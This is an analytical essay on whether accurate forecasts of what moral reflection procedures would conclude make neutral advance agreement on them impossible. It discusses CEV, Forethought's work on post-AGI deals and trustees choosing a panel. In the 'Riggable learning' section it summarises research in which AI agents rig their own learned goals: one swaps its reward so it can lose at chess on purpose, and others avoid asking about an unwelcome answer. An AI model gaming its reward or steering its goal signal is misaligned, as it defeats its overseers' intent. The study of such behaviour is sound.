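People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers built such an AI. He thought they would probably kill everyone by accident, as most well-meaning researchers would. He then imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were skilled enough to avoid this and cautious enough to worry about their own moral mistakes, but who still wanted Islam to triumph and the United States to burn.

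To protect themselves against errors they can't see, these programmers ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew writing a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. One suggests telling him to follow the Qur'an, but he would never do it. He might accept more general advice if they could point out that he would want them to follow it too.

Yudkowsky then follows whatever advice he would give the terrorists, and imagines what they would advise him. He thinks they would tell him to distrust his present opinions and extrapolate what he would want if he knew more. They would ask him to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they would also want him to extrapolate far enough for everybody else to see the truth of Islam, which they expect would happen. Both sides therefore recommend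 something like CEV.

Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether two such cautious projects would have anything left to fight over. He expects they wouldn't know either, and "as long as we didn't know, we could agree not to care".

This is Yudkowsky's clearest appeal to ignorance, but the programmers in his story are not ignorant in the way Ruth was before she lifted her palm. The terrorists expect the process to vindicate Islam, and Yudkowsky does not. They agree on the process because their forecasts differ, like the two councillors who each expected wards to favour their own party.

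When Yudkowsky considers letting someone inspect the AI's conclusion before it takes effect, he says he would advise the terrorists to set up a lot of safeguards. He doesn't want them to discover that everyone will end up an atheist; he wants them to "think of Islam triumphant, and not be tempted to meddle". He evidently suspects that they would withdraw their support if they knew, in which case their endorsement was never neutral.

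The thought experiment also contains an argument that doesn't depend on ignorance. Yudkowsky says he will delete people's names from any advice before he reads it, so nobody can advise him to hand them the world. Like Rawls's veil of ignorance, this excludes certain reasons regardless of what anyone knows. A terrorist who knew exactly what CEV would conclude could still accept the argument, but only if he cared more about following the advice he gives to others than about the triumph of Islam.

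### Two scientists and the mass of the electron

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article that Yudkowsky edited, uses a gentler example. Millikan believes an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, while Nannikan believes it is a million times lighter. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, and both would object to a halfway compromise. But they could both accept an AI that weighs evidence by the rules of probability and prefers simpler explanations. The article adds that this method is easier to agree on if the AI hasn't yet produced an answer or doesn't tell them what it is.

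It isn't obvious why two honest scientists should find it easier. If Nannikan trusts the method and learns that it will support Millikan, he should change his mind about the electron and keep trusting the method. He has a reason to turn against the method only if he is surer of his figure than of the method. On a moral question, he might well be surer of his own answer, like the trustee who was so sure of his view about fish that the forecast lowered his opinion of philosophers.

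The comparison also assumes that both people are asking the same question. An electron has one mass, but Arbital accepts that people probably don't all share the same underlying moral question, so Alice and Bob might still disagree after ideal reflection. The case for cooperation then relies much more on nobody knowing what each person's reflection would conclude. If Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes instead of Bob's, and asks Carol, Dennis and Evelyn to support her, she has to convince them that her wishes are more likely than Bob's to match their own. She can't easily do this while nobody has worked out anyone's extrapolated wishes, so they might as well agree to include everyone. A good forecast of those wishes could give her the evidence to convince them.

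Arbital presents early agreement as one of CEV's main purposes. For example, Alice, Bob and Carol can agree now on what Dennis and Evelyn should do with an AI they will build later. The article suggests setting up commitments and checks now to make sure Dennis and Evelyn are still working on CEV when they build it.

Yet Arbital also reassures people by telling them what CEV would probably conclude. It argues that vegans don't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so even a small minority that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. That may be right, but it gives vegans a reason to support the procedure that depends on its expected result. Someone who looks forward to hunting in that world could use the same forecast as a reason to oppose it.

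### Checking the answer without choosing it

Programmers who look at CEV's conclusion may be tempted to overrule it if they dislike it, but programmers who never look may fail to notice that they have made a mistake. Arbital illustrates the problem with ancient Greeks who somehow build a superintelligence. If they look at the future it has planned, they will be horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle, and they may override it. If they refuse to look, a fault in their design could turn the world into paperclips.

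Yudkowsky warned in 2004 that disliking the result of a procedure is poor evidence that the procedure is faulty. Americans in 1800 would have been appalled by much of the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He thinks any better future is bound to contain something that would horrify people today.

One possible safeguard is what he calls a Last Judge. The programmers would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded to look at the outcome and return a single bit, 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop. Arbital's example is a volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else. But the programmers can still learn something from one bit. If a devout judge answers 0, her colleagues may guess that the future she saw had no place for their religion.

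Yudkowsky's rule is that the programmers may have an off switch but not a steering wheel. The off switch becomes more like a steering wheel if the programmers can switch the AI off, change the design and try again. Suppose that each design independently has a one in four chance of leading to the future the judge wants, and that she rejects everything else. She gets that future 25 per cent of the time with one attempt, 58 per cent with three and 99 per cent with sixteen.

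Yudkowsky would allow about three tries, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, and would be extremely reluctant to allow sixteen. He uses "gerrymandering" to mean searching acceptable designs for one that suits you especially well. Someone choosing a district map from thousands of legal ones does much the same thing.

He also worried that most people might be selfish even after reflection. In 2004 he refused to write a bill of rights into the starting design to guard against this, because "predetermining the outcome makes it a farce". Arbital considers a case in which 90 per cent of people would, after reflection, vote to let themselves own artificial people as slaves. It proposes giving those who contributed to the project an up-or-down vote.

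The AI would first extrapolate everyone's wishes. It would then extrapolate the contributors' wishes, giving more weight to those who had contributed more, and let these extrapolated contributors accept or reject the first result. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes again, but leave out any part of a person's thinking that would disregard other people if it had the power to do so. If the extrapolated contributors rejected the new result too, the AI would shut down.

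These votes would take place inside the AI, so no living contributor would see the result and be tempted by it. The AI would also remove tactical reasons for voting no, such as hoping that the next version would be better. The contributors could therefore block only a future they found too horrible to allow. But the veto would still belong to particular people, and everyone else would know this before the AI had concluded anything.

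### Whose views count

A commenter on Arbital's article objects that people can already argue about who should have a say and how much weight each should get. Alice may want equal weight for everyone now alive, while Bob wants to include every creature whose wishes the AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol is rich and would weight people by their present influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would include everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn has many children and would count future generations. Each can see roughly whom the proposals favour without knowing what outcome CEV would produce.

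The commenter doubts that any of these options is obvious enough for everyone to settle on it. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator, so they seem a strange way to avoid a conflict over AI. A more natural approach might be to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to break the agreement. Greater wealth would help people who only want to live happy lives, but those who care about the rest of the world would still compete for resources.

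Arbital defends including all living people and nobody else, partly because that rule is simple. It also argues that animals and the dead won't withdraw their political support if the programmers leave them out, and that people can still choose to include them after reflection. But because ignoring the powerless seems unkind, it would include young children and uncontacted tribes, who can't withdraw support either. A trustee who cares about fish could fairly ask why that reason applies only to humans.

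Rules for combining people's wishes can also have predictable winners. In one model mentioned on Arbital, representatives of different moral views bargain with each other. In 2023 Yudkowsky added an objection from Thomas Cederborg and accepted it. In the original version, each representative has a random chance of becoming dictator if bargaining fails. Suppose that 1 per cent of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the others' heaven is good.

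If the other 99 per cent value an empty future at 0, heaven at 1 and hell at −100, failed bargaining is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to them, so they would prefer an empty future. The 1 per cent could therefore demand all the world's resources in return for not creating hell. Cederborg could work this out without running the procedure or knowing where anyone's reflection would lead, and so could a member of the 1 per cent.

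Some people never regard CEV as neutral. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* reports that a fair number of people hear such indirect plans as just another political opinion.

### If reflection doesn't lead to agreement

The research organisation Forethought has published several arguments about what people should settle before AI becomes much more powerful. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse put the appeal to ignorance in an endnote. Nobody yet knows what they would want after reflection, so people are behind a veil of ignorance. They might be much more willing to accept a widely endorsed way of reflecting now than after they have done the reflection themselves. (In Buchanan's terms, this is a veil of uncertainty.)

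Most of MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay gives little reason to hope that people would end up agreeing. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be near each other after 10 metres, but far apart after 100 miles. They also model reflection as a random walk, in which the average distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave people ten times as far apart on average.

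They suggest that much of today's moral agreement exists because health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any goal. That agreement could break down once people have plenty of all three and have to decide what to use them for. Even two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters might disagree about which experiences are best.

If this is right, some people who endorse a reflection procedure will lose badly by the standards they would later hold. That doesn't make the endorsement unreasonable, since Ruth and Omar also knew that one of them would lose the toss. But many supporters may expect everyone to agree in the end, and so may not realise they are accepting a gamble.

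MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that most people would act on what they would conclude after reflection. They suspect that many would find the idea senseless or see their idealised self as an undesirable alien creature. Others would expect reflection to leave their views unchanged. They might happily endorse a procedure in advance, but they would be relying on a confident prediction of its result.

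MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in bargaining between people who know what they want. Suppose most people want a pleasant, fairly ordinary future, and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. This bargain doesn't depend on ignorance, but it would be much harder to strike if both groups wanted as many galaxies as possible. Some groups might also use threats to extort concessions.

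The timing of the bargain still matters, because someone who would settle today for a comfortable life may want every further resource for her moral cause once she has that life.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain from AI

People can also try to agree in advance on how to share the wealth and power that AI might create. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI firms make a binding promise to donate a meaningful part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. It suggests a threshold of about 1 per cent of the world's economic output, which is now more than a trillion dollars a year. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford says in its summary of the proposal that the clause should be in effect before any firm has a serious prospect of such profits.

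The legal argument for the clause relies on the windfall being unlikely, more than on nobody knowing which firm will get it. American company directors have to act in the company's interests, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that they can still sign, because the promise has a low expected cost and could improve relations with employees, customers and governments. If a firm would have to donate $200 billion after a windfall, a one in a thousand chance of that windfall makes the expected cost $200 million. An even chance makes it $100 billion, which the directors would find much harder to justify. A forecast could therefore weaken a likely winner's legal case for signing as well as its desire to sign.

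In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar argument about the United States and China. Each might prefer a guarantee of 20 per cent of the world's future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. But once one country has developed superintelligence, it no longer has an incentive to share. Within a country, nearly everyone might now support rules to stop a tiny group from taking over the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain massive power from AI, those people will do more to keep it, and it may be too late for such rules.

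Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates the argument with a numerical example. Two powers are racing for control of 10,000 units of resources, and the loser will be left with 1. Each values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. If the odds are even, the race is worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 100 units. A deal needs 200 units to satisfy them both, which leaves 9,800 to share.

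| Favourite's chance of winning the race | Share of resources left after satisfying both sides |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 60.2% |
| 95% | 36.9% |
| 99% | 8.8% |

Both sides would accept an equal split as long as neither had more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning. The two factions dividing a provincial budget stopped agreeing at about 75 per cent because they minded risk less. New information shrinks the gains from a deal even when nobody knows in advance which side it will favour. If the odds are even today and a forecast will move them to nine to one, the share left over will fall from 98 to 60 per cent whichever side the forecast favours.

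Forethought's paper also describes deals about moral questions. Ava would value resources much more if objective moral truths existed, while Ben would value them equally either way. They could agree that Ben pays Ava if an AI they both trust concludes that such truths exist, and Ava pays Ben if it concludes that they don't. They would choose the AI, the wording of the question and the date beforehand.

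In a similar example, the answer that matters most to Ava has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and Ava and Ben will each have 50 units of resources whatever the answer is. Ben would sell Ava all 50 of the units he will have if her answer is right, in return for 6 of the units she will have if it is wrong. If a forecast raised the probability of her answer to 90 per cent, she would get fewer than 6 units for all 50 of hers, and at 100 per cent Ben would sell her nothing.

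A comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, the forum post announcing the paper, proposes that the United States and China agree early to build a joint superintelligence aligned to "the good". Each government might sign because it expected "the good" to resemble its own values, as Yudkowsky's terrorists expected everyone to see the truth of Islam.

Forethought's paper compares such early deals to a choice behind Harsanyi's or Rawls's veil of ignorance, though it notes that the veil is only partial. It suggests that the last period of deep shared ignorance about very long-lasting outcomes may be the time before an expected intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress as AI improves itself.

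The same reasoning can apply to individuals. If AI might radically change the economy, a well-paid lawyer can't count on staying well paid, so she has a selfish reason to want a society that treats its poorest members decently. The argument has less force for someone who owns a large part of an AI company and expects to get richer. As with the Polish parties, his confidence affects what he will agree to, whether or not his forecast is right.

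According to the paper, the main risk of early deals is that people would make them before they were wise enough. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources. It also suggests letting a later AI cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. That AI would have to distinguish bad decisions from bad luck, and whoever lost would have an incentive to claim that the deal was a bad decision.

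Enforcing the deal may be even harder. A country that becomes confident it can take nearly everything has a strong reason to break its promise to share, and no higher authority can stop it. Forethought suggests that the two countries could build AI systems that enforce the deal even against their makers. Before either country gained too large a lead, each would have to verify that the other's system worked as promised.

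## Does accurate forecasting make neutral advance endorsement impossible?

Proposals such as CEV ask people to agree on a way of settling moral questions while nobody knows the answer. A good enough forecaster could give them the answer before they agree. Someone who thinks this would make neutral endorsement impossible could argue as follows:

1. An accurate forecaster can tell people what each available reflection procedure would conclude.
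2. People who know this will choose between the procedures by their conclusions.
3. If someone chose a procedure by its conclusion, her endorsement is not neutral.
4. Therefore, once people have such a forecaster, nobody can neutrally endorse a reflection procedure in advance.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is only partly true.

### Testing the premises

Nobody has yet shown that a forecaster can predict the outcome of two years of moral argument, and some procedures may have no settled result to predict. But the argument holds even if the forecaster is much less accurate. Suppose an AI gives a panel of philosophers a 70 per cent chance of siding with the fish, and a panel drawn by lot a 30 per cent chance. A trustee who cares only about the fish can raise the chance of a favourable ruling by 40 percentage points by voting for the philosophers, and so has a strong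 reason to choose a panel by its expected conclusion. The strength of that reason depends on how much the forecasts differ between procedures. If every respectable panel would side with the fish, even a perfect forecast gives the trustees no reason to prefer one panel to another, though some may now prefer to have no panel.

The second premise is false if it is meant to apply to everyone, since some informed people in the laboratory knowingly passed up the rule that suited them best. But if all the trustees have to agree, a few partisans can block any panel whose conclusion they dislike. This makes neutral endorsement by the board almost impossible, even though each trustee is capable of it.

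Whether choosing by the conclusion makes an endorsement partial depends on what "neutral" means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

| A trustee's endorsement is neutral if... | Can she still give one after seeing the forecast? |
|---|---|
| she gave it without knowing the likely result | No |
| her reasons do not mention the result | Yes, but she may deceive herself about her reasons |
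| every side can accept the procedure | Sometimes, depending on the result and the alternatives |
| she would have given it whichever way the forecast pointed | Yes, but this is harder to do, and hard to prove if she likes the result |

People can endorse a procedure without knowing its result and still be partisan, as Yudkowsky's imagined terrorists are, so neutrality is not simply ignorance of the outcome. If it were, accurate forecasting would make neutral advance endorsement impossible, because a forecast ends that ignorance by definition.

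A trustee might support the philosophers because they have studied the question for longer than anyone else. The forecast doesn't weaken that reason, but she may be wrong about her own motives. Vermeule cites research on self-serving bias, the tendency to judge as fair whatever suits one's own interests. A trustee who cares about fish may honestly believe that she admires philosophers for their training, even though she would have called them unworldly if the forecast had shown them voting the other way. She could guard against this by ranking the panels in writing, with reasons, before she reads the forecast.

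A procedure can be neutral in the sense that every side can accept it, which is a fact about the group rather than about anyone's motives. A forecast often ends this kind of neutrality because the side that is going to lose refuses the procedure, but a forecast can also create it. For example, trustees who feared that a panel would spend the whole budget on fish might accept the panel once they learn that it would spend a tenth of the budget on them.

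To see how the test in the last row works, suppose half the trustees would endorse the philosophers whatever the forecast, and the other half only if they liked what it predicted. If the forecast favours the fish, every trustee who cares about fish will endorse the philosophers, so her endorsement doesn't show which half she belongs to. A trustee on the other side will endorse them only if she belongs to the first half. Endorsement therefore proves a trustee's neutrality only when she dislikes the forecast outcome.

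Each trustee could instead sign two statements before the forecast arrives, one for each way it could go, saying what they will do in that case. This would at least show what they intended.

### Why a moral conclusion differs from a seat count

A forecast of what a careful panel would conclude is also evidence about the question itself, unlike a seat projection. A trustee who trusts the panel can change her mind about fish and still support the panel, so the forecast can bring two trustees into agreement, whereas a seat projection would divide two parties.

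But her trust in the panel may depend on whether she likes the conclusion. Suppose three trustees all think the panel is equally likely to be reliable, giving the right answer 90 per cent of the time, or no better than a coin toss. They differ only in how likely they think it is that fish matter a lot. A perfect forecaster then announces that the panel will conclude that fish do matter a lot.

| Trustee | Chance that fish matter a lot, before and after the forecast | Chance that the panel is reliable, before and after the forecast |
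|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 5%, then 11% | 50%, then 22% |
| Undecided | 50%, then 70% | 50%, then 50% |
| Convinced | 95%, then 98% | 50%, then 63% |

All three have applied the rules of probability correctly. If the panel were going to reach the opposite conclusion, the sceptic would gain confidence in it and the convinced trustee would lose some. So a trustee can weigh the evidence honestly, without wanting any particular answer, and still endorse the panel only if it is going to agree with her. The other trustees would find it hard to tell her honest doubts from the excuses of someone who dislikes the result.

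Agreement about the panel's reliability would help only partly. If everyone knew that such panels were right 90 per cent of the time, the forecast would raise the sceptic's estimate from 5 to 32 per cent. She would still think that fish probably don't matter much, and that the panel was probably about to make a mistake. It also seems hard to establish such a record, since people disagree about the right answers to most moral questions.

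It may therefore be unreasonable to ask people to stand by a procedure no matter what it is forecast to recommend. If a panel were going to recommend torturing people for fun, a sensible trustee would conclude that something had gone wrong with the panel. It is fairer to ask her to be as suspicious of surprising conclusions she likes as of those she dislikes.

### One procedure in twenty

The trustees have far more than two panels to choose from. Suppose they list 20 respectable procedures, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of concluding that the foundation should spend nearly everything on fish. The chance that at least one reaches this conclusion is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. A trustee who wants this conclusion will get it 10 per cent of the time if she picks blindly, but if she alone has the forecasts, she can get it about 88 per cent of the time by proposing a procedure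 that reaches it. She can also defend that procedure on its merits, because all 20 are respectable.

*Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016), a paper on cryptography, gives the general formula. If each of *n* options has a chance *p* of having some property, a person who can pick freely among them gets that property with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The trustees could easily have 120 options, from five ways of choosing members, four reading lists, three AI advisers and two voting thresholds. If each option had a 1 per cent chance of reaching a particular conclusion, there would be a 70 per cent chance that at least one of them reached it.

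Cryptographers have studied this kind of manipulation in detail. Much internet encryption relies on a mathematical curve that a standards body has chosen for everyone. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, write with heavy irony as advisers to Jerry, who chooses the curve and secretly knows how to break a small fraction of the curves that everyone else considers safe. Users check his curve against public criteria, so he keeps searching among the curves that pass until he finds one he can break. Bernstein and colleagues show that plausible versions of the criteria for Brainpool, a standard from 2005, would let Jerry aim for a weakness that affects only one curve in a million. (They used harmless made-up properties in place of real weaknesses.)

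A trustee's good justification for the procedure she picked is therefore weak evidence that she picked it innocently. The other trustees also need to know how many alternatives she could have justified equally well. Forethought accepts that Ava and Ben would have to negotiate over which model should settle their moral bet and how to word the question, but expects they could agree while the answer is unknown. If Ava could predict how each of five models would respond to each of ten wordings, she would have 50 chances to find the answer she wanted.

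Real procedures would not be fully independent. If the 20 procedures belong to four families whose members always agree, the forecaster's chance falls from 88 to 34 per cent. If all 20 agree, it is 10 per cent, the same as picking a procedure at random. So if careful moral reflection usually reaches the same conclusion, a forecaster gains little by choosing the procedure. MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to doubt that reflection converges in this way.

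### Forecasts that only one side has

If every trustee sees the forecasts, they will probably argue openly about which conclusion they want, and they may never agree. If only the chair sees them, she decides the result, and the others can sincerely endorse her proposal without knowing what the forecasts show, as Ruth could when Omar had seen the coin.

However, the chair's choice of procedure may reveal what she knows. Myerson's *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (1983) describes the dilemma of someone who has private information and designs a procedure for others. To conceal her information, she must choose the same procedure regardless of what it is, but it may affect which procedure she prefers.

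Suppose the other trustees think there is a 30 per cent chance that the chair has the forecasts and wants to spend nearly everything on fish, and that otherwise she is picking blindly from the 20 procedures. When she proposes one, they should put the chance that it leads to spending nearly everything on fish at 0.3 × 88 + 0.7 × 10, or about 33 per cent, rather than the 10 per cent for a blind pick. They would suspect an honest chair just as much, because she can't prove that she never ran a forecast.

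A chair could reveal nothing by always proposing the same procedure, with a clause that lets her choose the reading list in the second year. She could then use the forecasts to make that choice. The trustees should therefore look for any discretion that a procedure leaves to the person who proposed it.

Publishing the forecasts would remove the chair's advantage, but it would also end any agreement that depended on shared ignorance. A board that can't prevent private forecasting may still prefer to publish.

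### Riggable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe precisely what changes when someone can foresee the answers. They study AI systems that learn what to aim for while already acting on what they have learned. In their main example, a child asks one of her parents whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking would earn her 10 points and medicine 1.

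They call a learning process *unriggable* if the learner's own choices make no difference, on average, to the goal she ends up with, and *riggable* otherwise. Let *m* be the chance that the mother says "banker" and *f* the chance that the father does. The child's process is unriggable only if *m* and *f* are equal. If she has no idea what either parent will say, both are 1/2. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", *m* is 1 and *f* is 0, and she can choose her career by choosing whom to ask. She follows the same rule for obeying her parents in both cases, and they may be the same people, so the cases may differ only in what she knows.

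The list of 20 procedures is unriggable in this sense as long as the trustees know only that each has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the extreme conclusion. A perfect forecast makes their choice riggable because it typically identifies about two procedures that will reach it and 18 that won't. A weaker forecast that gives some procedures a 15 per cent chance and others 5 per cent also makes the choice riggable, though the trustees have less to gain.

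Armstrong and colleagues call a process *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts that the learner can't affect. This is a stronger condition. The child's process meets it if she knows that her parents agree with each other but not what they think, because asking either one reveals their shared answer. The trustees would be in this position if they knew that all careful panels reach the same conclusion.

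An unriggable process can still go wrong, because equal odds in advance don't guarantee that it will reach its conclusion for good reasons. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI normally earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gains when its side loses. The process is still unriggable, because the chance that the AI will be rewarded for a white win remains one half. But the AI will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

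Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid, with two parents, money and a stethoscope in separate squares. When the agent could predict that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and went for the money. Because it had not asked, it still treated each career as equally likely to be right, and it scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the parents' standard. When it could predict that its mother would say "banker", it still went to ask her, although this reduced its score from 9.9 to 9.5, because only her answer could settle its goal. Trustees with a forecast could likewise avoid convening any panel that would give an unwelcome answer, or spend two years on a panel whose answer they already knew, to gain its authority.

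As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the goal to something the learner can't change, such as what the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. The trustees could similarly bind themselves to the panel they would have chosen if nobody had made a forecast. But somebody has to decide to count the mother's answer rather than the father's, and a designer who already has the forecasts can choose the conclusion by making that decision. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, the trustees would have to give up most of their chances to correct mistakes.

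*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers people whose values change over time. It compares the values they would most likely end up with under an AI's best strategy with those they would most likely develop if the AI did nothing. If the two differ, the AI has an incentive to push people towards the values its strategy produces. The trustees could apply this test to the panel's AI adviser, which might be rewarded for producing a quick consensus. But the test uses the values people would develop without the AI's influence as its baseline, and people can also reason badly when left alone.

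### Keeping the forecast from the people who choose

The trustees could decide not to commission a forecast, or commission one and seal it until they have chosen a panel. Vermeule describes several rules in American constitutional law that keep decision-makers uncertain about who will gain. Some require laws to apply only to future conduct or to use general terms, and others make decisions long-lasting or delay their effect.

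Most of these rules work only if people can't predict far ahead. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, for example, a change in congressional pay can't take effect until after the next election of representatives. A member who might lose her seat can't be sure she would receive the rise she is voting for, unless she has an excellent election forecast. Likewise, Vermeule's case for laws that apply only to future conduct depends on predicting being harder than looking back, which may not be true for a strong forecaster.

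A ban on forecasting is also hard to enforce, because one person with a good model can break it quickly. If ten groups have a stake in the choice and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of making a secret forecast, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. Only the groups that cheated would then have a forecast, whereas without the ban everyone could have seen one.

Even a successful ban has drawbacks. A forecast may be the only warning that a procedure is faulty, which is why Yudkowsky considered letting a Last Judge look at the result. Vermeule argues that uncertainty also makes people less active, because self-interest motivates much of what they do. Someone who can't tell whether a panel would help fish may not raise money for it.

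Conflict-of-interest rules can work even when outcomes are predictable. In 1791 the members of the French Constituent Assembly, who were writing a new constitution, barred themselves from election to the first legislature under it. Even if they had predicted exactly how powerful the legislature would be, none of them could have gained a seat in it. The foundation could similarly exclude trustees who own fish farms. But it can't exclude everyone with a moral opinion about fish, and a forecast gives those people a reason to take sides even if they have no money at stake.

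### Committing early

People could choose a procedure before anyone can forecast its outcome. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that deals made in shared ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power.

Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, examines how far contracts can produce efficient results when people know different things, focusing on when they commit. Agreeing before anyone has private information avoids the chair's dilemma, but the agreement must still hold after people learn more, and Holmström and Myerson show that even an efficient rule may not.

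The side that is going to lose can also undermine an agreement without openly breaking it. Vermeule points out that later decision-makers can escape an earlier decision by interpreting it narrowly. If the trustees have promised to follow the panel's verdict on farmed fish, those who dislike the verdict could argue that the promise doesn't cover shrimp, or that a fish raised in a pen in the sea isn't farmed. People who expect this have less reason to choose a moderate rule, since the other side may not respect it.

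A time limit would reduce the damage from an early mistake. Forethought gives the example of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But a party that has become stronger by the time of the review can demand better terms. Each review of a reflection procedure would also be a new choice, and the trustees might by then have much better forecasts.

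It may also be hard to tell whether it is still early enough to endorse a procedure neutrally, because the trustee most eager to settle the matter this week may have already seen a forecast.

### Drawing the procedure by lot

The trustees could publish all 20 forecasts and then draw one procedure at random. Nobody could use the forecasts to control the result, because nobody would know which procedure would be drawn. If two of the 20 procedures would lead to spending nearly everything on fish, that conclusion has a 10 per cent chance, as it did before the trustees had any forecasts.

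Whoever writes the list then has the advantage. If there are 200 respectable procedures, about 20 will reach the extreme conclusion, and a forecaster could list only those. The trustees could prevent this by closing the list before anyone can make a forecast, which is another early commitment. They could also let each camp nominate ten procedures, but each camp would choose ten that favoured its own side, and the draw would amount to a coin toss between the two camps' opinions.

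Random selection could also be hard to defend in public. American law uses it to select jury pools and panels of judges, but Vermeule finds hardly any of it in constitutional law. He cites the political theorist Jon Elster's explanation that people are reluctant to admit that reason can't settle a question. Once the forecasts are public, choosing a procedure by lot also settles the conclusion by lot. The trustees would have to explain why they let chance decide twenty years of spending instead of arguing about which procedure was best.

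### Bargaining over the result

Finally, the trustees could stop looking for a neutral procedure and bargain over the money. Suppose the foundation spends £10 million a year, and a court will freeze all of it if the trustees can't agree. Those who care about fish might accept a guaranteed £4 million and leave the other £6 million to the other trustees. Both camps prefer this to a freeze, even if they know exactly what every panel would conclude.

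The bargain depends on each camp being able to block the other. If the fish camp has enough votes to choose the philosophers on its own, and knows what they will conclude, it doesn't need to offer anyone a share. Similarly, a great power that is confident enough of winning the race has no reason to split equally with its rival. Guaranteed shares therefore work best when the two sides are evenly matched, or when they agree on the shares before a forecast shows that one side is stronger.

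Some moral questions are also harder to divide than a budget. People who think it is wrong to own artificial minds would not be satisfied with a law that allowed it in half the world. Fish can't bargain for themselves, so their share depends on how many trustees happen to care about them. If fish matter as much as those trustees believe, £4 million a year may be far too little, and if they don't, the foundation will waste most of it. The trustees wanted a panel to find out whether fish matter that much.
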